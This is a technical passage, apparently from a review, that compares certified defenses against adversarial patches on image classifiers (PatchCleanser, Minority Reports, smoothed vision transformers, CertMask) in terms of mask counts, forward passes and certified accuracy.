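The PatchCURE paper contains a second comparison, which Xiang and colleagues ran on newer hardware with models trained on less data. They report two settings of PatchCleanser on ViT-B, one chosen for robustness and one for speed:

| | Undefended | Robust setting | Fast setting |
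|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.7% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 0% | 61.1% | 55.1% |
| Images per second | 191.7 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| Time for a single image (ms) | 7.5 | 460.6 | 82.7 |
| Operations per image (billions) | 17.6 | 1,205 | 216 |
| Graphics memory (MB) | 361 | 2,303 | 647 |

The fast setting processes about six times as many images per second, but it lowers clean accuracy by half a point and certified accuracy by six points. It is still 15 times slower than the undefended model, and would need three graphics cards to keep up with the 30-frame-per-second camera.

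Xiang and colleagues do not state the number of masks in either setting. They describe the figures as results for PatchCleanser's default configuration, which uses 36 masks in the robust setting. The number in the fast setting can be inferred from its operation count, which is equivalent to 216/17.6 = 12.3 passes of the undefended model. A 4 × 4 grid would take at least 16 passes per image, which is too many. A 2 × 2 grid would take only four passes on each of the 55.1% of images that pass certification and at most 16 on the rest, so its average could not exceed 9.4. If the operation count is an average over ordinary clean images, 3 × 3 is the only square grid that fits.

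With nine masks, the average clean image takes 3.3 passes beyond the first round. Testing one disagreeing mask takes nine passes, so the defense tests an average of 0.36 disagreeing masks per image. Each image that enters the second round requires at least one such test, so at most 36% of clean images enter it. If only two labels occur in the first round, at most four of the nine masks can disagree, so at least 9% of images must enter the second. The operation count does not narrow this range further, because a few images with many disagreeing masks can produce the same count as many images with one.

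The same calculation for the 36 masks of 64 pixels gives an average of 0.90 tests per image. A larger share of the 96-pixel masks caused a test (4.0%, against 2.5% of the 64-pixel masks), but there are so few 96-pixel masks that their second round still adds far fewer passes.

The saving should also hold under attack. A 32 × 32 patch overlaps at most four of the nine masks. If all the masks that leave the patch fully visible lead to the same wrong label, the defense needs between 18 and 45 passes. In the same case, the default grid needs between 72 and 360 passes at nearly every patch position, and up to 612 at the worst one, where the patch touches 16 masks. With nine masks, an attacker who produces many different labels can force at most 81 passes, or 45 if the system stores its results.

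Using nine masks on a strong model can also be better than using a full set on a weaker one. In the PatchCURE experiments, PatchCleanser on a ResNet-50 processed 10.6 images per second, with 78.3% clean and 53.1% certified accuracy. The nine-mask setting on ViT-B is faster and has higher clean and certified accuracy, even though a ResNet-50 needs less than a quarter of ViT-B's arithmetic per pass.

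Xiang and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy when they varied the number of masks in PatchCURE, whose masks hide internal features instead of pixels.

### Training the model to cope with larger masks

The certified accuracy of a mask set depends partly on how the model is trained. Training can teach the model to recognise more images under pairs of masks, without adding forward passes in deployment or affecting the proof.

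PatchCleanser's standard training method is a form of Cutout, which blanks out parts of the training images. Xiang and colleagues place two 128 × 128 masks at random positions on each 224 × 224 training image. When the defense used 36 masks against a 2% patch, this training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% for a vision transformer, which is already more robust to hidden regions. The gain was far larger on Street View House Numbers, a set of photographs of digits, where the ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3%.

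Random masks are often easy because many fall on the background. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained on the masks on which the model performs worst. They noticed that models trained with random Cutout failed on some two-mask images even when enough of the object was visible to recognise it. Such failures count against certification, although a better model could avoid them.

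The most damaging pair of masks is the one with the highest loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Finding it for certain would mean trying all 1,296 ordered pairs (666 without duplicates) for every training image, and again whenever the model changes. Saha and colleagues replace this with a greedy search they call Greedy Cutout:

1. Apply each mask on its own and keep the one with the highest loss.
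2. Leave that mask on the image, add each of the other masks in turn, and again keep the one with the highest loss.
3. Train the model on the image with both masks applied.

The search takes N forward passes in the first round and N − 1 in the second, for a total of 71 with 36 masks and 17 with nine. It can miss the worst pair, since two masks that each hide half of a dog may do little harm separately but together hide the whole dog. A miss makes the training example less useful but doesn't affect certification, which still checks every pair.

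A variant of the search needs fewer forward passes because it uses both large and small masks. Saha and colleagues defend against a 3% patch, 39 pixels wide, for which the formulas give nine masks of 100 × 100 pixels or 36 of 69 × 69. Each large mask hides exactly the area that four neighbouring small masks hide together. The search first finds the worst large mask in nine passes, then tries only the four small masks inside it. It repeats both steps to choose the second mask, with the chosen small mask already on the image. This takes 26 passes and yields two training images, one with large masks and one with small masks.

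With nine masks, training a ViT-B with Greedy Cutout instead of random Cutout raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 52.5% to 57.7%. The best result Saha and colleagues report for this architecture is an increase from 58.1% to 62.3%. That result probably used 36 masks, because 58.1% is close to the 59.0% that Xiang and colleagues obtained with 36 masks against the same patch size. If so, nine masks with Greedy Cutout certify almost as many images as 36 masks with random Cutout, using well under a quarter of the forward passes.

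The number of masks still matters after better training. Both sets improved, and the larger set's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 4.6. But better training lets a designer reach a given certified accuracy with fewer masks. Saha and colleagues also tested convolutional networks and four other datasets, and report gains over random Cutout across them.

The extra work happens only during training. ImageNet has 1.3 million training images, so a greedy search with nine masks adds about 22 million forward passes per epoch. Using nine masks instead of 36 saves about 56 passes per clean image. These savings offset one epoch of searching after the defense has classified roughly 400,000 clean images, which takes less than nine hours at 12.5 images per second.

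### Mask-aware training on traffic signs

Saxena and colleagues used traffic signs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. They could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in their test sample with a normally trained convolutional network, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

Their mask-aware training uses random pairs from the defense's own mask set, without any search. For each training image, it draws one mask uniformly from all 36. Half of the time, it draws the other from the 16 masks in the interior of the grid, and otherwise from the full set. Training uses only masked images. The ResNet-50 experiments use images of 128 × 128 pixels and patches of 20 × 20. With six masks per axis, the formulas give a mask size of 38 × 38.

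| Model | Certified, normal training | Certified, mask-aware | Clean, normal training | Clean, mask-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 1.7% | 53.5% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 96.1% | 93.7% |

Clean accuracy here is measured on the defended model. The small decline in accuracy suggests that the model learned to use other cues, such as the parts of a symbol that stay visible around a central mask.

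The gain in certified accuracy is very large, but the comparison does not show that the choice of masks produced it. The baseline was trained without hidden regions, not even the random Cutout in PatchCleanser's standard recipe. Random Cutout alone gave a similar gain on house numbers, where the digit also sits at the centre. A fair test of mask-aware training would compare it with random Cutout and Greedy Cutout on the same signs. Saxena and colleagues also trained each model only once.

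The experiments all used 36 masks, so it is still unclear how well a smaller set would work on signs. With three masks per axis, each mask would be 56 pixels wide, and one would be nearly centred on the sign, hiding the middle 44% of its width and height. Training would have to make up for a much larger loss of information than with 38-pixel masks.

### When the patch is larger than expected

All of these certificates depend on the assumed patch size. The masks are just large enough that at least one always covers a patch of side p, but a larger patch can sit where no single mask covers it. Xiang and colleagues state the limit as p = m − s + 1, which is 32 for the default set. A 33-pixel-wide patch that starts at pixel 32 runs to pixel 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second begins at pixel 33, so each leaves one column of the patch exposed.

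Only about 4% of the positions of a 33 × 33 patch are not fully covered by any of the 36 masks. For a 40 × 40 patch, about 34% are not. The attacker knows the grid and needs only one such position, so even a low percentage gives little protection. A single exposed column of pixels may well be too little to fool the model, but the proof no longer holds for any image. Larger masks do not provide a safety margin. The 96-pixel masks of the 3 × 3 set also cover patches only up to 32 pixels, because their extra width only makes up for the longer stride.

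The patch's shape matters as well as its area. A strip of 16 × 64 pixels has the same area as the 32 × 32 square, but a 64-pixel mask hides the strip's full length only if the mask and strip line up exactly.

The size of a printed sticker in pixels is hard to estimate because it depends on the camera. A sticker becomes twice as wide in the image when its distance from the camera halves. Assuming a larger patch than expected is safer, but it requires larger masks. With six masks per axis, planning for a patch 40 pixels wide instead of 32 increases the mask side from 64 to 70 pixels, which is the same size a 5 × 5 grid would need for the smaller patch.

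Planning for a 64-pixel-wide patch, which has four times the area of a 32-pixel one, requires 90-pixel masks. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images with these masks, compared with 62.1% for the 32-pixel estimate. The lower figure applies even if the actual patch is only 32 pixels wide, because certification depends on the masks, not the actual patch. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The number of passes in the first round stays the same, so a designer can gain a safety margin by giving up only certified accuracy, or use more masks to keep each one small.

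### Several patches

The pass counts for two patches generalise to any number. For K patches, the first round goes through all combinations of up to K masks, and certification through all combinations of up to 2K. The number of passes with N masks is

C(N, 1) + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, k),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j masks out of N, and k is K for the first round and 2K for certification.

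| Patches (K) | First round, 36 masks | Certification, 36 masks | First round, 9 masks | Certification, 9 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 | 9 | 45 |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 | 45 | 255 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 | 129 | 465 |

A small mask set saves far more forward passes against two patches than against one. With nine masks, a two-patch defense takes 45 passes on a clean image that causes no disagreement, slightly more than the 36 that the default set takes against one patch.

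Certifying against two patches is difficult because the classifier must predict the right label with four masks on the image. For two 32 × 32 patches, four of the 64-pixel masks hide up to 33% of the image, and four of the 96-pixel masks hide up to 73%. A 2 × 2 grid cannot certify any useful classifier against two patches because its four masks together hide the whole image.

Defending against two patches instead of one lowers accuracy considerably, even with small masks. Xiang and colleagues compared one patch covering 2% of the image with two patches of 1% each, using 500 images per dataset. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 95.6% to 89.2%. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, it fell from 91.2% to 76.6%, a loss nearly as large as the 17 points on ImageNet. They did not publish a comparison of mask counts for two patches, so the accuracy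 of a nine-mask set against two patches is unknown.

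## Whether one round of masks is enough

Using fewer masks reduces the number of forward passes in both rounds of double masking. Dropping the second round would save more, because no image would take more than N forward passes and certification would not need to check pairs of masks. One round is enough to guarantee that a patch is detected. It can also guarantee recovery of the correct label if each masked copy hides nearly all of the image, but accuracy then drops a lot. With small masks like PatchCleanser's, recovery is not guaranteed even if the classifier is correct under each mask alone. CertMask claims recovery from one round of small masks, but its proofs leave out the step that chooses the label.

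### Detection by agreement

The simplest detector returns a label only if all N one-mask labels agree. It certifies an image if all N labels are correct on the clean version, since the mask that hides the patch still gives the true label.

Certification takes N forward passes, or 36 with the default masks, compared with 666 for double masking. Inference also takes at most N passes and can stop as soon as two labels differ. A patch that causes disagreement therefore tends to reduce the number of passes the detector needs, whereas double masking needs more passes when labels disagree.

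This approach goes back to McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, whose original design tolerates some errors on clean images. Their masks are two pixels wider than the patch and move one pixel at a time, so a 3 × 3 group of neighbouring masks hides the patch completely. The detector works in three steps:

1. Record the label under each mask in a grid.
2. Look at every 3 × 3 group of neighbouring labels. If all nine agree, the group counts as a vote for that label. Otherwise it abstains.
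3. If all the votes are for one label, return it. If two labels receive votes, raise the alarm.

An error under one mask makes only a few groups abstain, whereas in the simplest detector it would cause a false alarm. The certificate is just as strict as before, because it requires every group to vote for the true label, which happens only if every one-mask label is correct. If a group abstains on the clean image, an attacker can place the patch where that group hides it. The views without the patch then cast no vote, and the attacker may be able to make all the other groups agree on a wrong label.

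In the full version, a group votes for a label if the model's average confidence in it exceeds a threshold, leaving out the lowest of the nine values. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but certifies fewer images. McCoyd and colleagues report three settings for CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels and a 5 × 5 patch:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (detection) |
|---|---|---|
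| Low | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Medium | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| High | 92.4% | 43.8% |

The undefended network's accuracy was 92.5%, so the high setting barely lowers clean accuracy. The defense worked very poorly without training on partly hidden images.

The published layout leaves a gap in the proof at the image border. Only one mask fully covers a patch in the corner, because the other eight would have to extend past the edge. The views that hide the patch therefore do not form the complete group that the proof requires. Masks that extend past the border would close the gap. The simplest detector avoids this problem because it needs only one mask that hides the patch.

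Moving the mask one pixel at a time also takes many passes. The CIFAR-10 layout has 26 × 26 = 676 masks, and a 32-pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image would require 191 × 191 = 36,481. For larger images, McCoyd and colleagues suggest moving the mask s pixels at a time and making its side p + 3s, where p is the side of the patch. For the 32-pixel patch, s = 16 gives 80-pixel masks at 100 positions within the image. A covering set with masks of the same size needs only 16. The extra passes reduce false alarms but do not make the certificate easier to obtain.

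Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 74.3% for the detector on ImageNet. This is the share of images that the model labels correctly under each of PatchCleanser's 36 masks. Two-mask correctness also requires correct labels under each mask alone, so with the same model and masks, double masking cannot certify more images than the detector.

### Other mask shapes and two patches

*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) proves a more general form of the detection result, in which the views can be of any kind as long as every allowed attack leaves at least one of them unchanged.

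One suggestion is to hide full-height bands instead of squares, so that the mask has to move in only one direction. But for a fixed number of passes, squares hide less of the image. For nine masks to cover every position of a 32-pixel patch, each band must be 53 pixels wide, which hides 24% of the image, while each square hides 18%.

Their result also allows one round of masks to detect two patches. They treat the image's left and right edges as joined, and its top and bottom edges too, so a mask that runs off one side continues on the opposite side. On the 14 × 14 grid of tokens, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 3 × 3 tokens. Two patches are never more than seven tokens apart in either direction, measured the shorter way round, so a 10 × 10 window can always cover both.

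This window has 196 positions, so detection takes at most 196 passes. Trying all combinations of up to two of the 36 default masks takes 666 passes. But each window hides 51% of the image, whereas two default masks hide at most 16%.

### Recovery by majority vote

Recovery has to produce the correct label even when the views disagree. A majority vote can do this if the patch is visible in only a minority of views. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) keep one narrow column of the image and hide the rest. They move the column one pixel at a time, wrapping around at the edge, so a 224-pixel-wide image gives 224 views. They then return the most frequent label across these views.

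Earlier smoothing methods chose which pixels to keep at random, so their guarantees held only with high probability. There are few enough column positions to try them all, which makes the guarantee certain and takes only 32 passes on CIFAR-10, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 before.

The certificate depends on how many views a patch can touch. Let the patch be m pixels wide and start at pixel i, and let the column be b pixels wide. The two overlap if the column starts anywhere from i − b + 1 to i + m − 1. That is

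Δ = m + b − 1

positions. In the worst case, all Δ of these views labelled the clean image correctly and now give the same wrong label. The true label loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the true label's lead shrinks by 2Δ. It still wins if its lead on the clean image was more than 2Δ.

With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, the patch can change at most Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 votes, so the true class must lead by more than 100. Suppose it has 163 votes and a single rival has the other 61, a lead of 102. If the patch switches 50 votes, the true class still wins by 113 to 111. With 162 votes to 62, the lead is exactly 100, and the same attack produces a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so they can certify that image only if the true class has the lower number.

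This method cannot work with small masks. The lead cannot exceed the number of views, so the patch must be absent from more than half of them:

| What each view hides | Views | Views a 32-pixel patch can touch | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of PatchCleanser's 36 masks | 36 | 35 | more than 70, impossible |
| A 200 × 200 square, at every position | 50,176 | 21,615 | more than 43,230 (86% of views) |
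| All but a 19-pixel column | 224 | 50 | more than 100 (45% of views) |

Li and colleagues use the 200-pixel squares, with rounded figures, to show why large square masks do not work well for voting either. A mask this large leaves a horizontal and a vertical strip visible, and a patch that touches either strip can affect the label.

### The cost of voting

Each 19-pixel column shows the classifier only 8.5% of the image, so clean accuracy falls sharply. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, tested such columns on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The defense lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 51.5%, and certified accuracy was 18.3% against a 2% patch. A vision transformer handles narrow columns better, but its certified accuracy of 38.3% was still far below PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

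Voting in one round can still be slow. The smoothed ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds to label 1,024 images, while the undefended network took 0.67 seconds. The ratio is 223, which matches the 224 passes per image. Double masking with the default masks takes only 36 passes when the one-mask labels agree.

Smoothing has two advantages over covering masks. First, its views do not depend on patch size, so one set of labels can be checked against a patch of any size. For a 40-pixel patch, Δ rises to 58 and the lead must be more than 116. Second, certified accuracy falls gradually as the patch grows, from 43.8% against a 1% patch to 34.3% against a 3% patch for the smoothed vision transformer, whereas a covering mask set provides no certificate once the patch is too large for its masks.

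The other advantage is that the margin can be checked on a live image. The proof works for any two images that differ only inside one patch, whichever is clean. If the top label on an incoming image leads by more than 100 votes, the clean version of that image must get the same label. This proves that a patch did not change the label, but not that the label is correct. An attack can make this check fail by reducing the lead. Only a lead of more than 200 on the clean image is certain to stay above 100 under attack.

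### Why one-mask labels cannot settle recovery

With small masks, the true label may survive in only one view. Correct labels under every single mask do not tell the defense which view that is. Suppose there are four masks, each patch fits under exactly one of them, and the classes include y, A and B. The following two attacks produce the same labels:

| Image | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 |
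|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image of class y | y | y | y | y |
| Same image, patch under mask 1 | y | A | B | B |
| Clean image of class A | A | A | A | A |
| Same image, patch under mask 2 | y | A | B | B |

Two clean images, with correct labels y and A, are each classified correctly under all four masks. When the first image is attacked, mask 1 hides the patch, so the prediction under that mask is still y, and the attacker changes the other three to A, B and B. When the second is attacked, mask 2 hides the patch, so the prediction under that mask is still A, and the attacker changes the other three to y, B and B. Both attacked images now produce the labels y, A, B and B, so a defense that uses only these labels must give the same answer for both and is wrong on at least one. A majority vote returns B, which is wrong for both.

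One more forward pass, with masks 1 and 2 applied together, can distinguish the two cases. The patch is hidden in both, so if the clean images have two-mask correctness, the model predicts y in the first case and A in the second. Double masking and challenger masking both use pairs of masks in this way.

Designing a patch that produces exactly these labels may be difficult in practice. A particular network might have a property that makes it impossible, but a proof of recovery would then have to establish that property, which correct one-mask labels on the clean image do not imply.

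Using more information than the labels would not remove the problem. Suppose a classifier identifies a delivery company from a photograph of its van. Two clean images show vans that are identical except that one has company Y's logo at the front and rear, and the other has company A's logo in both places. Masking either end leaves one logo visible, so the classifier can label both images correctly under any one mask.

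An attacker can replace the front logo on Y's van with A's, or the rear logo on A's van with Y's. Both changes produce the same picture, with A's logo at the front and Y's at the rear, so no defense can recover the correct label for both original images, no matter how many passes it makes.

Double masking does not certify both of these images. Once two masks hide both logos, the images are identical and the model gives them the same label, so at least one lacks two-mask correctness.

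### What CertMask claims

Lyu and colleagues presented CertMask at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2026. It places small masks so densely that each possible patch fits completely under at least k of them. In the main experiments k is 6, with three overlapping masks horizontally and two vertically. The defense makes one pass for each mask and then chooses a label:

1. If all the labels agree, return that label.
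2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most frequent label.

The second step makes sense if exactly k masks hide the patch and the attacker changes the label under all the others. The true label then appears k times.

Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask achieves 75.5% certified accuracy with a vision transformer on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Clean accuracy is also slightly higher, at 84.5% compared with 83.9%. They attribute the improvement to hiding less of the image, since CertMask never applies two masks at once and its masks are 48 pixels wide instead of 64.

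Such a design has several advantages. Smaller masks leave more of the object visible, and a fixed number of passes makes response times predictable. All the passes can run in parallel because none depends on the result of another. The placement of the masks also ensures that at least one view hides the patch, which a detector needs.

### What the proofs cover

The abstract states that the paper proves the coverage condition sufficient for certification. Lyu and colleagues give proofs of four theorems in the extended version:

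- Theorem 1 describes when a mask fully covers a patch in one dimension.
- Theorem 2 gives a minimum number of masks for covering every position once in one dimension.
- Theorem 3 gives a minimum number for covering every position k times in two dimensions.
- Theorem 4 shows that repeating a simple grid k times takes at most twice the minimum in Theorem 3.

The four theorems are about the positions of masks and patches and don't involve the classifier's predictions, so they cannot show that the voting rule returns the correct label. The conference version states the same theorems and refers to the extended version for the proofs. Neither version proves that the voting rule is correct or describes the test that decides whether an image counts as certified.

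The rule fails on the four-mask example, where k = 1. The labels y and A each appear exactly once, so the rule does not determine which to return, and returning either one will be wrong for one of the two images.

It can also fail in two simpler ways. Suppose the true label is B and the attacker changes one of the four labels, giving y, B, B and B. The rule returns y because it appears exactly once. With k = 6, an attacker could win by getting the same wrong label from exactly six views, even if all the others are correct. A majority vote would return the correct label here.

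An attacker can also let more than k views keep the true label. If seven views keep it and all the others give the same wrong label, no label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the wrong majority label.

This can happen even when every view that shows any part of the patch gives the wrong label. In the setup for a 2% patch, the rows of masks are 8 pixels apart and the masks extend 16 pixels beyond the 32-pixel patch. If the top of the patch lines up with the top of a row, the patch fits under three rows instead of two. At least nine masks then hide it, so the true label appears at least nine times. Changing the rule from "exactly" to "at least" k times would fix this case, but not those where two labels qualify.

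These examples do not show how easily an attacker could defeat CertMask on real photographs. Lyu and colleagues report clean and certified accuracy but not accuracy under attack. One could test this by taking images they count as certified and optimising a patch to produce one wrong label in exactly k views.

### What the 75.5% may measure

CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues report for detection. The figures would be similar if Lyu and colleagues had counted an image as certified whenever all its one-mask labels were correct, a test that is valid for detection but not for recovery. The similarity alone is weak evidence that they did, because the two experiments used different masks and separately trained models.

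Lyu and colleagues also compared two ways of covering a 3% patch six times. One repeats the same grid of masks, and the other shifts the masks to new positions. The repeated grid had 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, the same as a grid that covers each position once. Repeating a mask gives the same label again, so it cannot affect whether all the labels are correct.

Shifting the masks lowered certified accuracy to 74.0%. One would expect this drop from a test that requires every label to be correct, because more distinct masks provide more chances for an error. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to heavier masking, but they kept the mask size at 56 pixels, so each view hides the same area. They also say clean accuracy rose because a higher k means fewer masks, but by their own formula a higher k means more masks.

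The results for large patches are hard to reconcile. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy of about 62% with 120-pixel masks, and about 66.8% against patches of 130 pixels. A mask must be at least as large as the patch it hides, so the higher figure requires larger masks, which should make the images harder to recognise.

The reason for these figures is uncertain without a description of the certification test. If the test was agreement on the correct label, 75.5% would be a valid result for detection, but comparing it with PatchCleanser's 62.1% would mean comparing two different guarantees. CertMask would then also have to raise an alarm when the labels disagree.

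### How many passes CertMask takes

Lyu and colleagues describe CertMask's cost as O(n), meaning proportional to the number of masks n, and PatchCleanser's as O(n²). CertMask's cost is fixed, but O(n²) is PatchCleanser's worst case. On clean images, PatchCleanser's cost is usually also proportional to n, and its n is much smaller.

They do not state how many masks they used, but their formula gives the number. For an image of side L, masks of side M, a patch of side p, and coverage of c horizontally and d vertically, it is

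⌈cL / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈dL / (M − p)⌉.

With a 224-pixel image, 48-pixel masks, a 32-pixel patch and coverage of 3 × 2, this is ⌈672/16⌉ × ⌈448/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, with one pass per mask for every image. That is about 33 times the 36 passes double masking takes on a clean image whose labels agree, and more than the 666 it takes in the worst case with stored labels.

Neither version of the paper reports run times. Xiang and colleagues measured 191.7 images per second for an undefended ViT-B. At that rate, 1,176 passes would take about six seconds, compared with about half a second per image for PatchCleanser's most robust setting.

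The formula gives 14 × 14 = 196 masks for covering each position only once, but PatchCleanser's construction covers all positions with 144 masks of the same size. The counts differ because Lyu and colleagues allow the centre of the patch to be anywhere in the image, even so close to the edge that part of the patch lies outside. Their minimum in Theorem 2 therefore does not apply to patches that must lie entirely within the image.

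The following table compares the methods on ImageNet with a vision transformer and a 32-pixel patch:

| Method | Passes per clean image | Guarantee | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement detector, 36 masks | at most 36 | detection | 74.3% |
| Column smoothing | 224 | recovery | 38.3% |
| CertMask | 1,176 | recovery claimed, voting rule unproved | 75.5% |
| Double masking, 36 masks | 36 if all labels agree | recovery | 62.1% |

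The smoothing passes take less computation than the others when the transformer skips the hidden parts of the image.

Challenger masking provides recovery, and its worst-case number of passes grows linearly with the number of masks. It certifies the same images as double masking and takes at most 71 passes with 36 masks. With CertMask's 1,176 masks, it would take up to 2,351 passes per image, and certification would have to check 692,076 mask pairs.

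## Dropping hidden tokens in vision transformers

Column smoothing and double masking both run the network on partly blank images. A vision transformer can leave out the tokens that lie entirely in the blank area, which reduces the computation in each forward pass but not the number of passes. The reduction is large for column smoothing, which hides more than 90% of the image in each view, and small for double masking with the default masks, which hide 8%.

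### Why a transformer can skip blank areas

A convolutional network slides its filters over a regular grid and needs a value at every position, so blank pixels take as much computation as any others. Salman and colleagues found that a smoothed ResNet-50 took equally long with 19-pixel and 37-pixel columns. A program could crop out a column and process it as a narrow image, but cropping would not help with double masking because the visible area around a square mask is not a rectangle.

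A vision transformer can process any number of tokens, because attention averages over however many tokens there are and the fully connected layers process each token separately. Each token includes its position vector, so a token from the bottom left of the image still encodes that location when its neighbours are missing.

Salman and colleagues process each view as follows:

1. Blank out the hidden pixels and turn the whole image into tokens with positions.
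2. Drop every token whose square is completely hidden.
3. Pass the remaining tokens through the attention layers.

The network may label the same view differently when hidden tokens are dropped instead of blanked, because a blank token still has a position and takes part in attention. On average the effect is small. Salman and colleagues found that accuracy on column views barely changed when they dropped the hidden tokens.

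### The cost of a layer

Let t be the number of tokens and d the length of the vector that represents each one. Salman and colleagues give the cost of processing a view as proportional to

t²d + td².

A standard transformer layer uses 12td² + 2t²d multiplications to process t tokens of dimension d. The first term, linear in t, comes from multiplying each token by the layer's weight matrices. The second term is quadratic in t because attention computes a weight for each pair of tokens.

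For ViT-B, d is 768 and t is 197, counting the class token. The formula gives 17.4 billion multiplications for the 12 layers, and turning the image into tokens adds 0.1 billion. The total agrees with the 17.6 billion operations that Xiang and colleagues report for the undefended model.

The quadratic term makes up only 4% of a layer's computation at this size. It would equal the linear term at t = 6d, or 4,608 tokens. For 224 × 224 images, the reduction in computation is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens dropped, and dropping half the tokens removes slightly more than half of the computation.

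### Smoothed ViT

An image column 19 pixels wide overlaps two of the 14 token columns at 14 of every 16 starting positions, and three token columns at the other two positions. So 196 of the 224 views keep 28 of the full image's 196 tokens, and the other 28 views keep 42 tokens. By the formula, processing all 224 views takes as much computation as 35 full passes of ViT-B.

The measured times agree with this estimate. Salman and colleagues report that a smoothed ViT-B takes 31.5 seconds to process 1,024 images, about 33 times the undefended model's 0.95 seconds. Without dropping tokens, 224 full passes would take about 213 seconds.

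They also report that a smoothed ViT-S, a smaller transformer with 22 million parameters, is 10.7 times as fast as a smoothed ResNet-50. The undefended ViT-S is already 1.7 times as fast as the undefended ResNet-50, so dropping tokens accounts for the remaining factor of about 6.4.

A further saving comes from using only every s-th column. With a stride of s = 10, the number of views falls from 224 to 23. The table gives the results for ViT-B against a 32-pixel patch, with the computation estimated from the formula:

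| Column width | Stride | Views | Computation (full passes) | Time for 1,024 images (s) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 224 | 35 | 31.5 | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| 37 | 1 | 224 | 52 | 58.7 | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| 19 | 10 | 23 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 68.3% | 36.9% |
| 37 | 10 | 23 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 72.6% | 36.1% |

Wider columns raise clean accuracy by about four points because the classifier receives more of the image. Certified accuracy hardly changes because the patch also touches more views, which offsets the gain. Wider columns also require more computation because they keep three or four token columns instead of two or three.

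The transformer's advantage over convolutional networks is smaller when both use columns of a suitable width. Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of the smoothed ResNet-50 from 18% to 27% by training and testing it on 37-pixel columns. ViT-S gained only 1.3 points from wider training columns but was still six points ahead of the ResNet-50.

Each view can also keep a square block of the image instead of a column. With 75-pixel blocks, dropping hidden tokens lets ViT-S process these views 4.85 times as fast, but a stride of 1 produces 50,176 views per image. Even with the best stride and block size tested, certified accuracy for ViT-B was up to five percentage points lower than with columns.

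### Stride and the vote margin

The stride also changes the lead that the true label needs in the vote. With patch width m and column width b, a patch can touch

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

views, and the lead must exceed 2Δ. For a 32-pixel patch, 19-pixel columns and a stride of 10, Δ is 5, so the lead must be more than 10 out of 23 votes. The appendix by Salman and colleagues prints this formula with s in place of b, which can give too low a value, but their reported accuracies fit the version above.

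Because of the rounding, certified accuracy does not change smoothly with the settings. At a stride of 10, widening the columns from 19 to 25 pixels raises clean accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3%, but also raises Δ from 5 to 6 and lowers certified accuracy from 36.9% to 35.2%. A designer should therefore choose the column width and the stride together.

The formula gives a slightly low result when the stride does not divide the image width. Columns wrap around at the edge, and with a stride of 10 the last one starts at pixel 220, four pixels before the first one starts again. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge touches six columns, which start at pixels 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the lead must be more than 12.

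Salman and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 36.9% for both 24-pixel and 32-pixel patches at this stride, which indicates that they used Δ = 5 for both. With Δ = 6, the accuracy for the 32-pixel patch would be 31.4%, the figure they report for a 40-pixel patch. A stride that divides 224, such as 8 or 14, avoids the problem.

### Band attention and masked pretraining

Two later defenses keep the column vote and change the transformer or its training. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) restrict attention to isolated bands of tokens, a design they call ECViT. Tokens exchange information only within their band, so each band's result is the same as if all the other tokens were missing. They also pretrain the network to reconstruct image content from partial views.

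In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, ECViT has 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, both the highest among defenses that use column voting. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 76.4%, compared with 67.6% for Smoothed ViT.

ViP, the defense by Li and colleagues, uses a transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder. This pretraining removes most of an image's tokens and teaches the network to reconstruct the missing parts, so the network learns to work with incomplete sets of tokens before it is trained on column views. Li and colleagues then used the same training recipe as Salman and colleagues, which makes the effect of pretraining easy to isolate.

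With 19-pixel columns and a stride of 1, certified accuracy rose from 38.3% to 40.3%, and clean accuracy from 69.3% to 70.4%. Doubling the training to 60 epochs raised certified accuracy to 41.4%. The larger ViT-L reached 45.4% at a stride of 5, compared with 39.6% for ViT-B, but each pass takes about 3.6 times as much computation. Masked pretraining adds no computation at inference.

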